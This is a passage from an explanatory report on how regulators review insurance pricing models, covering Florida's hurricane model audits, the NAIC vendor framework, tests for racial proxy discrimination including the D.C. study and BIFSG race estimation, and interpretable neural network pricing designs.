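One standard requires the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial components each to be sound, with none compensating for bias in another. For example, a model's wind component might make damage 20% too low while its building component makes it 25% too high. The errors cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the model reproduces the losses from past hurricanes, and a reviewer who compared only total losses with past claims would miss both errors. If the vendor later corrected only the wind component, every estimate would be 25% too high.

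The actuarial standards include tests that a reviewer can run without knowing how the model works internally. All else being equal, expected losses must fall as the deductible rises, and they must not rise as construction quality improves. A reviewer can run these tests on any model, including a neural network, that accepts data for hypothetical houses.

The vendor first submits a long public document that addresses each standard. The commission's Professional Team, which includes specialists in the relevant sciences, actuarial work and computing, then visits the vendor, where it can examine source code, data and test results that are not in the public document. The team reports on whether it could verify each standard, and the commission votes on whether to accept the model.

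In 2025 the team spent three or four days with most vendors. Its *KCC Professional Team Report* (2025) records a visit to Karen Clark & Company (KCC) from February 3 to 6, where the participants included the chief executive, software developers and a technical writer. The team visited Moody's in March, and CoreLogic/Cotality and Impact Forecasting in April. Its review of Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, took four days in March and one in April. According to the *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025), Verisk's participants included an information security manager, a software quality engineer and an outside peer reviewer. These roles fit the standards, which cover how a vendor tests and controls its software as well as the science.

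Insurance Journal reported that KCC and Cotality were the first to have models accepted under the standards then in force. The commission accepted Moody's model on June 12, about three months after the visit, and insurers could then use it in residential rate filings in Florida (Mixides, 2025, *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*). The commission has since issued new standards dated November 1, 2025. An acceptance therefore applies only to one version of a model under one edition of the standards.

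Florida lets reviewers see vendors' trade secrets while protecting them from public disclosure. Under state law, trade secrets used to build a hurricane model are exempt from public records requests. The commission may close the part of a meeting where it discusses them, but it must record that part. The public can still read the standards, the vendor's submission and the team's report. Because the inspection takes place on site, the vendor doesn't have to give its source code to the state, which would then have to store it securely.

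The state also paid for a public model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, based at Florida International University. Regulators can run the houses an insurer covers through it and compare the results with those from a private model. If the private model gives an average annual loss of $2,400 and the public one gives $1,600, the regulator can't tell from the gap which is wrong, but knows to ask whether the difference comes from storm frequency, wind or damage. The public model is also reviewed. The *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) describes an inspection of version 8.3 from May 27 to 29, with scientists from several institutions present.

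Florida's system is the strongest precedent in insurance for auditing a complex model that its owner wants to keep secret. But it depends on conditions that roof scores don't meet. The team inspected only six models in those four months, and each had distinct parts for wind, damage and insurance terms that a specialist could judge separately. A network that scores roofs isn't divided this way, so experts would have to rely more on its training data and its behavior. For instance, they could give it images of a house before and after the owner replaced the roof and check that the score improved.

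### California's wildfire models

California long required home insurers to base the catastrophe part of their rates on at least twenty years of past losses. This method is easy to reproduce but can be inaccurate. If wildfire losses are $50 per house in eighteen of the twenty years and $2,000 in the other two, the average is $245. When one of the $2,000 years drops out of the period and a $50 year replaces it, the average falls to $147.50. The wildfire part of the rate then drops by about 40%, even though the risk of wildfire is no lower.

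In December 2024 the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, adopted a regulation that lets insurers use wildfire catastrophe models in their statewide rates. In exchange, insurers must commit to covering more homes in areas with high wildfire risk. The insurance department and outside experts review a model before insurers rely on it in their applications. The department completed the first such review, of Verisk's wildfire model, in July 2025. Outsiders can take part in reviews, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the protected material.

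Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that this process would let insurers raise rates using secret "black box" models. It argued that the 1988 law written by its founder gives the public a right to see what insurers submit to justify a rate. Insurers had argued for years that past losses understate a growing risk, and they supported the use of models. They had practical concerns, including how long a review would take and how well the state would protect vendors' trade secrets.

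Consumer Watchdog's objection has some merit, because an outside expert who finds a flaw under a confidentiality agreement can tell the department but not the homeowners who pay for it. Florida reduces this problem by publishing its standards and a report on each inspection, and by maintaining a public model. California has been planning a public wildfire model, but insurers began using private ones before it existed. Going back to historical averages would not solve the problem, because averages that anyone can check may still be wrong.

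### The NAIC's plan for vendors

Florida and California review models for a few kinds of disaster. For other vendor models, each state still depends largely on what the insurer can obtain. The NAIC has been working on a common approach, which it first set out in its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025). Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the draft, which was released for comment on December 9, 2025.

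Under that draft, vendors of data and models would have to register before insurers could use their products. The draft covered life, health, property and casualty insurance, and applied to pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and reviews of whether medical care is necessary. A vendor would document how it develops, tests and changes its models, and agree to give regulators validation results, change logs and any bias tests. A senior officer would attest each year that these controls were working. States could also require a vendor to file a particular model, for example if its methods were "novel or opaque."

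The proposal drew 23 comment letters. The NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) includes minutes of a February 2026 meeting that record broad opposition to mandatory registration. APCIA called the draft unworkable and overly broad, and predicted that vendors with customers outside US insurance would refuse to comply. NAMIC wanted to limit it to vendors of pricing and underwriting models, leaving out data vendors. Laura Panesso of Verisk also favored a narrower scope, noting that there are probably hundreds, possibly thousands, of vendors. She encouraged every state to consider stronger confidentiality protections for filed models.

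The American Council of Life Insurers' *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) said that the council knew of nothing in any state's insurance code that allowed regulators to create such a registry, and proposed a voluntary one. In a letter published with it, the American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology companies, argued that fixed compliance costs would drive out small vendors and leave the market to a few large ones. It also pointed out that more than half the states already let vendors file personal-lines models directly. AHIP, a trade group for health insurers, asked for an exemption for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

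Consumer advocates disagreed about the burden of registration. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a nonprofit, compared registration to the forms a vendor fills out for any new client. He also warned that bad data from a marketing vendor could cause large problems whose source no one understands. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said regulators often tell consumers that they lack a mandate to investigate how insurers decide claims payments, and she urged the NAIC not to leave claims out.

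Regulators had their own reasons for wanting data vendors included. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada described a vendor that passed along driving violations from several states' motor vehicle departments. The states' laws differ, and insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for in Nevada, so even government records could lead to a wrong price. Sandra Darby of Maine wanted the framework to say how consumers could correct errors and to make clear that states would still require insurers to file vendor models and get approval before using them.

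According to the NAIC's summary, the working group had agreed by March to start with pricing and underwriting, and with a registry focused on vendors' governance. The NAIC's revised *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*, dated July 8, 2026, covers only those two functions in property and casualty insurance. Registration is now voluntary. A vendor that registers describes its governance, identifies the insurers that buy its products, reports material changes to its models and agrees to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines.

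The states would keep considerable power over vendors that don't cooperate. If a vendor doesn't supply what a regulator requests, the regulator may bar insurers in that state from using its model or data. This largely avoids the problem of legal authority, because the state would be restricting insurers, which it already regulates. A vendor can decline to register, but a ban would prevent it from selling roof scores to insurers in that state. The revised draft also leaves each state's filing requirements unchanged, which meets one of Maine's concerns.

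The annual attestation is harder to defend. A senior leader would have to attest that the vendor's models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. But a vendor can vouch only for its own work, such as its accuracy tests, and not for the relativities that insurers choose. A roof score doesn't affect the premium until an insurer files a relativity for it, and the same score could support a lawful surcharge of 40% at one company and an unjustified surcharge of 200% at another.

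### Who may see a vendor's model

Under the July draft, the NAIC would treat registry submissions as confidential. If a vendor marked something confidential, the NAIC would share it only with states whose laws let them keep it secret. Regulators in states with the strongest public records laws would therefore get the least information, unless their legislatures passed an exemption. The NAIC encourages states to give vendors the same protection they give insurers.

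A central registry also creates a target for hackers. In June 2026 attackers breached the NAIC system that assigns designations to insurers' investments. The breach disrupted financial reporting across the industry, and some systems were still offline in late August (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). The law firm Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) reports that the incident renewed concern about another planned NAIC portal, through which insurers would report cyberattacks. The same concern applies to a registry that might hold details of hundreds of companies' models. A breach would expose much less if the NAIC stored only governance documents and regulators inspected the models at the vendor, as in Florida.

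Consumers and regulators need different information about a model. When the working group discussed the draft on August 12, Nevada's regulators accepted that a model's mathematics, weights and methods should stay confidential, but they wanted consumers to know that an insurer had used a vendor's model and what data about them went into it, so that they could correct mistakes. This division is sensible because a homeowner can see that a photograph shows her neighbor's roof without knowing the model's weights.

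The July draft protects consumers less than the first draft, from December. Under the December draft, vendors should "allow consumers to access and correct records." Under the July draft, they should "explain how consumers can access and correct records." A vendor could satisfy the later version by explaining a procedure that is slow or narrow.

The working group did not adopt the draft in August. According to Carlton Fields, a smaller team was to revise it for possible adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. The NAIC's page for the working group listed a session for November 16, 2026.

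## Testing prices for unfair discrimination

A regulator who has examined every variable and every vendor's model may still not know whether Black drivers pay more than white drivers for the same risk, because rate filings don't show customers' race. In Washington, D.C., the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) had approved all car insurance rates as not unfairly discriminatory, and had examined specific insurers' models and concluded that they worked as intended. DISB then collected premiums from every car insurer in the District and had each driver's race estimated. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, which DISB released in November 2024, reports average annual premiums of $705 for white drivers and $1,031 for Black drivers.

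Whether that gap is discrimination depends on the definition.

### Cost, impact and proxies

Under the traditional insurance standard, a price difference is fair if it matches a difference in expected cost, no matter who pays more. Disparate impact depends on outcomes, so a pricing rule can have a disparate impact even if the insurer never looks at the protected trait.

Proxy discrimination is narrower than disparate impact. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) defines it as a disparate impact from a neutral-looking variable that is useful because it correlates with a prohibited trait. In one of the paper's examples, a car insurer learns who shops at a men's clothing store. If shopping there predicts claims only because the shoppers are men, an insurer that uses this information to set prices is pricing by sex, even if the law forbids it. A surcharge for old roofs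 has a disparate impact on Black homeowners if their roofs are older on average, but it isn't proxy discrimination, because old roofs are more likely to leak regardless of who owns them.

Proxy discrimination can happen without intent. A model trained to predict losses will use any available data that can substitute for a missing trait. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect the problem to grow as AI improves and firms collect more data.

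### A price without the proxy effect

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas that separate a variable's own effect from its use as a proxy for a protected trait. Let Y be a customer's claims cost, X the facts an insurer may use and D the protected trait. E[Y | X, D] is the average cost of customers who share those facts and that trait.

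Best-estimate price = E[Y | X, D]

Blind price = E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, d] × P(d | X)

Discrimination-free price = Σ E[Y | X, d] × P*(d)

Each sum runs over the groups d. The blind price, which Lindholm and colleagues call the "unawareness price," leaves out the trait, but it still depends, through the weights P(d | X), on how likely a customer with facts X is to belong to each group. The discrimination-free price replaces these with weights P*(d) that are the same for every customer, usually each group's share of all customers.

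Suppose customers in group A cost $100 a year and customers in group B cost $200, and half of all customers belong to each group. The insurer knows only whether a customer shops at a certain store, which has no effect on claims. Group B makes up 80% of the shoppers and 20% of everyone else. The blind prices are

Shops there: 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $200 = $180

Does not: 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $200 = $120

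The discrimination-free price is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150 for everyone.

The blind prices would do well in an ordinary model review. Shoppers cost $180 on average, so the coefficient would be significant and predicted losses would match actual ones. But a shopper in group A costs $100 and pays $180 because other shoppers cost more.

The formula keeps a variable's own effect. The same example can use a powerful engine instead of the store. The engine doubles a driver's expected cost, to $200 in group A and $400 in group B. Group B again makes up 80% of the drivers who have one and 20% of those who don't. The blind prices are $360 with the engine and $120 without it, a relativity of 3.0. The discrimination-free prices are $300 and $150, a relativity of 2.0, which is the effect of the engine alone.

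Group B still pays more on average, $270 compared with $180, because more of its members drive cars with powerful engines. This difference is a disparate impact, but it is not proxy discrimination as Lindholm and colleagues define it.

The new prices also bring in only $225 per customer, less than the average cost of $240. The insurer can fix this by changing the weights. With P*(B) at 0.6, the prices become $320 and $160, which average $240 and keep the relativity at 2.0.

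The method works with any pricing model, including a neural network, but the insurer needs to know the protected trait of the customers in its training data. Lindholm and colleagues reduce this requirement with a network that takes in only the permitted facts and produces a price for each group. The formula then averages these prices. The network also learns to predict the trait, so it can train on customers whose trait is missing. On artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete information. When many customers' traits were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records. The network still needs the trait for some customers, and the insurer may estimate a small group's costs badly.

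### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

European insurers may hold the data needed to test for discrimination on at least one trait, sex. On March 1, 2011, in the Test-Achats case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let member states permit sex-based insurance prices if accurate actuarial data supported them. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums on new contracts because of their sex.

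The trade group Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling* (2012) stresses that the court's reasoning was narrow. The judges objected to an exemption with no time limit and did not decide whether the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires equal prices for men and women, but insurers had to charge equal prices anyway.

A ban on pricing by sex leaves open whether insurers may use variables that correlate with it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may use such variables if they are "true risk factors in their own right." Car insurers may use engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's own size or weight.

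The guidelines contain no numerical test. An insurer with the engine data above could defend a surcharge for powerful engines, but it would still have to choose between a relativity of 3.0 and one of 2.0. It could calculate the difference, because the Commission lets insurers record customers' sex and use it for internal pricing and reserves, as long as a customer's sex doesn't change their premium.

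### Colorado's law and its missing test

US insurers rarely know a customer's race, and Colorado's 2021 law on insurance models, *Senate Bill 21-169*, does not require them to ask. The law bans unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits in pricing, underwriting, marketing and claims. It focuses particularly on outside consumer data, such as credit scores, and the models that use them. Using such data or models is unfair discrimination if they correlate with a protected trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," including losses.

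This definition combines disparate impact with a cost-based defense, and it may not cover proxy discrimination. In the store example, members of group B pay $168 on average and cost the insurer $200. An insurer could argue that their higher cost more than justifies their higher price, even though shopping at the store has no effect on claims.

The state's insurance division began with rules on how insurers manage their models, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to car and health insurers, but not home insurers, from October 15, 2025. An insurer that uses outside data must have board oversight, an inventory of data and models with version control, and monitoring for declining performance. It remains responsible for what its vendors supply. Each year an officer signs a report of at most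 ten pages. The framework must address discrimination by race, but need not address the many other traits listed in the statute.

An earlier draft would have required insurers to explain clearly how outside data or a model contributed to an adverse decision. According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the division replaced this duty with a weaker requirement to give people the information they need to take "meaningful action."

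These rules make models easier to audit, but they don't measure whether prices differ by race. In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test that would do so, for life insurance only. *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require an insurer to estimate each applicant's race from name and address and compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. The insurer could control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. It would have to investigate further if a group's approval rate differed by at least five percentage points, or if its premium per $1,000 of coverage was at least 5% above the average for all policies. Either difference would also have to be statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05.

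The insurer would then look for the variables responsible. It would fit one regression of premiums (or approvals) on all its variables and another that also included estimated race. If the coefficient of any outside-data variable changed between the two, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft.

This last step has a serious flaw, because it examines premiums instead of claims. In the store example, the premium is exactly $120, plus $60 for shoppers. Adding race to a regression of those premiums leaves the coefficient for shopping at $60, so a variable that works only as a proxy passes. If the outcome were claims, adding race would reduce the coefficient from $60 to zero.

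The draft could also classify harmless variables as discriminatory, because it makes no allowance for small changes in the coefficients. Real rating plans multiply their factors, so a linear regression fits the premiums only roughly, and adding almost any variable will change the coefficients a little.

The division has adopted neither the draft nor a replacement. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) still said that life insurers should expect to describe their testing in reports after the 2025 one. The division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, waiving the requirement for life, car and health insurers until testing rules exist, according to ResourcePro's compliance notice *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Nearly five years after the governor signed the law, insurers had to report how they govern their models but not whether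 the results differ by race.

Outsiders may learn little even after reporting begins, because the statute makes what insurers submit under it confidential. The commissioner may publish aggregated data, but journalists could not repeat the kind of analysis The Markup did with Allstate's Maryland filing.

### New York leaves the thresholds to insurers

New York's financial regulator adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the letter covers only underwriting and pricing. Colorado's statute also covers marketing and claims.

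The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a three-step assessment that insurers must document. The insurer first checks whether its use of outside data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. If it finds one, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet its business needs.

The letter suggests several measures for the initial check, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable outcomes by another's. If an insurer accepts 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The regulator set no passing score. According to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), insurers decide which thresholds and standards of proof suit each product.

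The search for alternatives is the most useful part of the letter, because a purely cost-based review doesn't include one. If two models predict losses equally well and one produces a smaller racial gap, the insurer has a reason to use that one. The lack of thresholds is a weakness, since two companies with the same ratio of 0.75 could both follow the letter and reach opposite conclusions.

### Estimating race from a name and address

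Colorado's draft and the D.C. study both rely on Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a method that regulators know from an older version used in fair-lending cases. It combines census figures on names with the racial makeup of an area:

P(race | surname, first name, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The customer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and 3% of the state's Black residents live in the customer's area, compared with 1% of its white residents. Multiplying the three figures for each group gives 0.4 × 2 × 0.03 = 0.024 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white, so the estimated probability that the customer is Black is 0.024 / 0.030, or 80%. An analyst who needs a single label picks the most likely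 group.

The method assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is false when relatives with the same surname live near each other. It also needs name tables. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), the Census Bureau publishes these only for names that appear at least 100 times, so the estimate for someone with a rarer name depends on location alone.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of the voters BIFSG labeled Black, 73.9% had said they were Black, but it identified only about 65% of all the Black voters and labeled 32% of them white. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) tested BIFSG on business borrowers. BIFSG identified 61.6% of the Black borrowers, and a version with better name data identified 76.6%.

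*STRATA* (2025) gives an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters for the older version, which uses surnames but not first names. It also cites earlier research in which the errors followed a pattern, with the method often mislabeling members of minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white.

Random mislabeling would make a racial gap look smaller. If Black drivers pay $100 more than white drivers and a quarter of the drivers labeled Black are really white, the measured gap shrinks to about $75, and to less if some Black drivers are also in the white group. In North Carolina, however, Xin and colleagues found a larger gap with inferred race than with reported race. They matched voters with average premiums for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used reported race, and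 $3.42 higher when they used inferred race. After controls for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gaps were $1.74 and $2.27.

The method uses addresses to estimate race, and the premiums also varied by address, so its errors were related to price. It might overstate racial differences in price by less, or even understate them, if premiums also reflected each driver's record and credit. But a 30% overstatement would matter under Colorado's draft, where a true difference of 4% could appear as 5.2% and trigger an investigation.

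### What Washington, D.C., found

The D.C. study is the main published test of car insurance prices by race that a US regulator has run on insurers' own data. It covers policies with one car and one driver from 2019 to 2021, a type that makes up 64% of the District's car policies. Drivers inferred to be Black paid 1.46 times as much as drivers inferred to be white. The ratio was 1.20 for Hispanic drivers and 1.02 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers.

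DISB then controlled for age, driving record, claims history, policy type and other factors. The gap between Black and white drivers fell only from $326 to $271. DISB had not collected credit-based insurance scores or data on home ownership, so it couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap these factors explained. The District has long banned territory as a rating variable, so insurers couldn't have produced the gap by charging more in certain neighborhoods. None of the insurers reported checking whether a factor correlates with race before using it.

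Losses differed even more than premiums did. Average losses for Black drivers were 2.38 times those for white drivers, so for each dollar of premium, insurers paid out about 63% more on Black drivers' policies. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the insurance industry quickly took this as confirmation that its prices are not unfairly discriminatory.

The industry has a good case under the cost-based definition, at least for the groups as a whole. The premiums also plainly differ by race, which is what a disparate impact test measures. But the loss figures don't rule out proxy discrimination. In the store example, group B costs twice as much as group A and pays only 27% more, yet the whole price difference comes from a proxy. To test for proxy discrimination in the District, DISB would have to fit a model of claims with and without race, using the variables that insurers use.

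DISB maintains that there is no evidence Black drivers are riskier behind the wheel. That is hard to reconcile with the loss figures unless one distinguishes driving skill, on which DISB had no data, from the cost of claims. DISB wants to study what causes the claims, including whether changes to infrastructure would reduce them.

The department set no maximum acceptable gap. It proposes a future "balancing test" for factors that correlate with both race and claims, under which an insurer could use a factor if its value in predicting losses outweighs its role as a proxy for race. It has not worked out how to weigh the two. Comparing a factor's ordinary relativity with its discrimination-free one, such as 3.0 with 2.0 for the powerful engine, would be a reasonable place to start.

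### Who pays when insurers ignore a cost difference

Insurers object that someone has to cover any cost that a price leaves out. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Drivers of Discrimination*, an industry statement against proposed limits on rating factors calls departures from risk-based pricing "a direct assault on actuarial science." European insurers made a similar argument in 2011, when their federation warned that prices could rise for a number of groups, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender*.

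The arithmetic supports them. In the store example, moving to a single price of $150 raises every non-shopper's price by $30. Non-shoppers would switch to any competitor that could still charge them $120, leaving the insurer charging $150 with shoppers who cost $180 on average. Such a rule therefore has to bind every insurer in the market. Even then, some people may buy less coverage, although compulsory liability insurance limits how far drivers can cut back.

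Scholars of proxy discrimination reply that the law has already settled who should bear this cost. If an insurer may not charge by race, charging for a variable that predicts only because it stands in for race defeats the ban. Schwarcz (2020), in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, also disputes that practices with a disparate impact necessarily make insurance markets more efficient. The store surcharge, for example, may not, since a customer can avoid it by shopping elsewhere without becoming any safer. The remedies that Prince and Schwarcz propose include collecting data on protected traits and using models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. The discrimination-free price is designed to isolate that power.

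The scholars have the better argument about pure proxies, because the insurers are objecting to the ban on using the trait itself. Their objection is stronger against a rule that equalizes average prices between groups. Such a rule could stop an insurer from charging more for a powerful engine, and drivers who chose a safer car would then save nothing.

The case is harder when a cost difference between racial groups reflects something the insurer hasn't measured, such as how people drive or the roads they use. The discrimination-free price would average out that difference along with the effect of race, making prices less accurate than they could be. Measuring the cause would be better. An APCIA representative told Congress in 2023 that studies directly connect credit scores with hard braking and acceleration. DISB would accept hard braking as a rating factor, but would apply its balancing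 test to a credit score used in its place. An insurer with telematics data could add braking to its model and see whether the credit score still predicts claims.

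## Neural networks built to be explained

An insurer can use a neural network and keep a readable rating plan if it restricts what the network may do. The actuarial consultant Carlos Arocha recommends treating networks as extensions of familiar GLMs, not replacements for them, in an abstract in the Insurance Data Science Conference's *Programme and Abstract Booklet* (2026). Actuaries have developed several designs of this kind, which differ in how much of the price a reviewer can read.

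Take the small network from the earlier example, in which being young multiplies the expected cost by 1.28 outside the city and by 1.65 in it. A GLM without an interaction term has to use one relativity for both places. If the four groups of customers are equally large, it arrives at a base price of $370 and a relativity of 1.49 for each variable:

| Customer | Expected cost | GLM price | Correction needed |
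|---|---|---|---|
| Older, outside the city | $403 | $370 | × 1.09 |
| Young, outside the city | $518 | $551 | × 0.94 |
| Older, in the city | $518 | $551 | × 0.94 |
| Young, in the city | $854 | $821 | × 1.04 |

Each GLM price is off by $33. One interaction term would fix this, but with thirty variables an actuary would have 435 pairs to consider.

### A GLM with a network correction

The most cautious design keeps the GLM and trains a network to correct it. Jürg Schelldorfer and Mario Wüthrich proposed this combined actuarial neural network in 2019. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, describe its basic form:

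mean cost = exp(GLM score + network output)

The GLM score is the usual sum of coefficients times variables, so the formula multiplies the GLM price by e^(network output), and an output of zero leaves the price unchanged. The modeler first fits the GLM and freezes it. The network then receives the same rating variables, and training adjusts its weights to fit the combined prediction to past claims as closely as possible.

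In the example, the network would learn outputs of 0.086, −0.062, −0.062 and 0.040, which are the logarithms of the four corrections. The insurer could file the GLM's relativities and a four-line table of corrections. With thirty variables, the table would be far too long, and the reviewer could follow the GLM but not how the network produced the number that multiplies its prediction.

An insurer could make that number less worrying by limiting it. If it replaced the network output with 0.095 × tanh(network output), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, no price could differ from the GLM price by more than about 10%. The reviewer would then know the most that the network could add to anyone's bill. But the insurer still couldn't readily explain to a customer why the network raised her price by 8% and lowered her neighbor's by 8%.

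Holvoet and colleagues also test a flexible version, in which training sets the weight of each part:

mean cost = exp(w1 × GLM score + w2 × network output + b)

This version is harder to file. If training sets w1 to 0.9, a relativity of 1.6 in the GLM table has the effect of 1.6^0.9, or 1.53, so even before the correction, the table no longer shows what customers pay. They also try replacing the GLM with boosted trees, which leaves no table of relativities for a reviewer to read.

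### Coefficients that vary by customer

Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich's LocalGLMnet puts the network inside the GLM. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* describes it as a way to learn coefficients that depend on the customer while keeping the GLM's structure:

ln(mean cost) = b0 + b1(x)x1 + b2(x)x2 + … + bp(x)xp

One network takes in x, all of a customer's variables, and returns p coefficients for that customer. The model multiplies each coefficient by its variable and adds up the results to make a prediction. Training compares the predictions with actual claims and adjusts the network. If the network returned the same coefficients for everyone, the model would be an ordinary GLM.

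An insurer could file a worked price calculation for any customer in the same form as a GLM's. It could also plot each coefficient across all customers. If a coefficient hardly varies, it can become a fixed relativity. Wide variation is a sign of an interaction, which the reviewer can ask about.

Let b0 be 6, since e^6 is $403. The young driver outside the city needs an age coefficient of 0.25, and the older driver in the city needs a territory coefficient of 0.25. The weakness appears with the young city driver, whose two coefficients must add up to 0.75, because the claims data don't determine how to divide that sum. The network might return 0.375 for each variable, or 0.50 for age and 0.25 for territory. Both give $854, but the filing would show a young-driver relativity of 1.45 in the first case and 1.65 in the second.

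A customer would ask how much less she would pay if she were older and still lived in the city, and only 1.65 is the correct answer. A reviewer who read 1.45 from the filing would get the wrong answer, and retraining the same network on the same data could change the filed figure without changing any price. To check the true effect, the reviewer would have to change the driver's age and run the network again.

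*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) tries to fix similar interpretability problems in a related design, a network that produces a separate linear model for each case. It adds a penalty during training and reports accuracy highly competitive with the best black-box models for tabular data. Those results are not specific to insurance, but they suggest that correcting the coefficients need not make predictions worse.

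### One curve for each variable

A neural additive model gives each variable its own small network and adds up the results. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt the idea to insurance. Leaving out some scaling weights, their formula with a log link is

ln(mean cost) = b + s1(x1) + … + sp(xp) + h12(x1, x2) + …

Each s is a curve for one variable, and each h is a surface for a chosen pair. Because no network receives more than two variables, a person can plot everything the model does.

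For the example, the model would contain these factors:

| Part of the model | Factor |
|---|---|
| Base price | $551.42 |
| Driver age | Young 1.206, older 0.829 |
| Territory | City 1.206, elsewhere 0.829 |
| Age and territory together | Young in the city or older elsewhere 1.064, others 0.939 |

The young city driver's price is $551.42 × 1.206 × 1.206 × 1.064, or about $854 after allowing for rounding. The young-driver relativity in the city is (1.206 × 1.064) / (0.829 × 0.939), which gives the correct 1.65.

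The base price here is higher than the GLM's because the model centers each curve to average zero over all customers on the logarithmic scale. Without such a rule, the additive model would have the same problem as LocalGLMnet, because the modeler could move part of the surcharge for young drivers from the age curve to the age-and-territory surface without changing any price. Laub and colleagues also add a penalty that discourages overlap between a pair's surface and the curves for its two variables.

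If age were entered in years, the network would produce a curve instead of two factors, but the insurer could still file the curve as a table. Ages 18 to 100 would take 83 lines, and every combination of those ages with car ages from 0 to 30 would take 2,573. The insurer would use the network to draw the curves, and anyone could then look up a price, and the state could check a bill, without running it, as with a GLM that has interaction terms.

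Laub and colleagues limit the number of curves in three stages. They first train ten models with only single-variable curves and drop the variables whose curves are nearly flat. They then test pairs of the remaining variables one at a time and keep those that most improve predictions on a separate set of policies. Finally, they retrain all the chosen parts together. On data from a Belgian car insurer, this left seven curves and five pairs. The customer's sex was among the four variables they dropped.

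One of the five pairs was longitude and the age of the car. An insurer filing this model would have to explain why the effect of a car's age changes from west to east across Belgium. There may be a good reason, but a reviewer might suspect that the pattern will not recur. In an ordinary neural network, the same interaction could affect prices without anyone knowing.

The design leaves out interactions of three variables, so it would miss a surcharge that belongs only to young drivers of powerful cars in the city. Laub and colleagues leave the number of curves and pairs to the modeler's judgment. The curves can also mislead a reviewer who looks at them alone. Once the Belgian model included pairs, the separate curves for driver age, car age, latitude and longitude mattered less, because much of their effect had moved into the surfaces.

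### Forcing a direction or a smooth curve

Regulators and actuaries often know something about a curve's shape before they see the data. Many European car insurers use a bonus-malus score, which rises after a driver makes claims, and expected costs should rise with it. A network trained on limited data may produce a curve that dips in the middle, so a driver with a worse record pays less.

One remedy adds a penalty to the training error whenever the curve falls. This discourages dips but doesn't rule them out, because a dip can reduce the error by more than the penalty adds. Laub and colleagues instead replace the variable's network with a lattice, a set of values at fixed points with straight lines between them. Suppose a training step produces the values 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40 for four bonus-malus levels. The algorithm moves them to the nearest set that never falls, which is 0.10, 0.225,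 0.225 and 0.40. It repeats this after every step, so the finished curve cannot fall between any two levels. If the model also pairs the bonus-malus level with another variable, the surface fitted to that pair needs the same constraint, or the total price could still fall as the level rises.

To get a smooth curve, they penalize bends. For points one year apart, the penalty is proportional to the sum of

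|s(x + 1) − 2s(x) + s(x − 1)|

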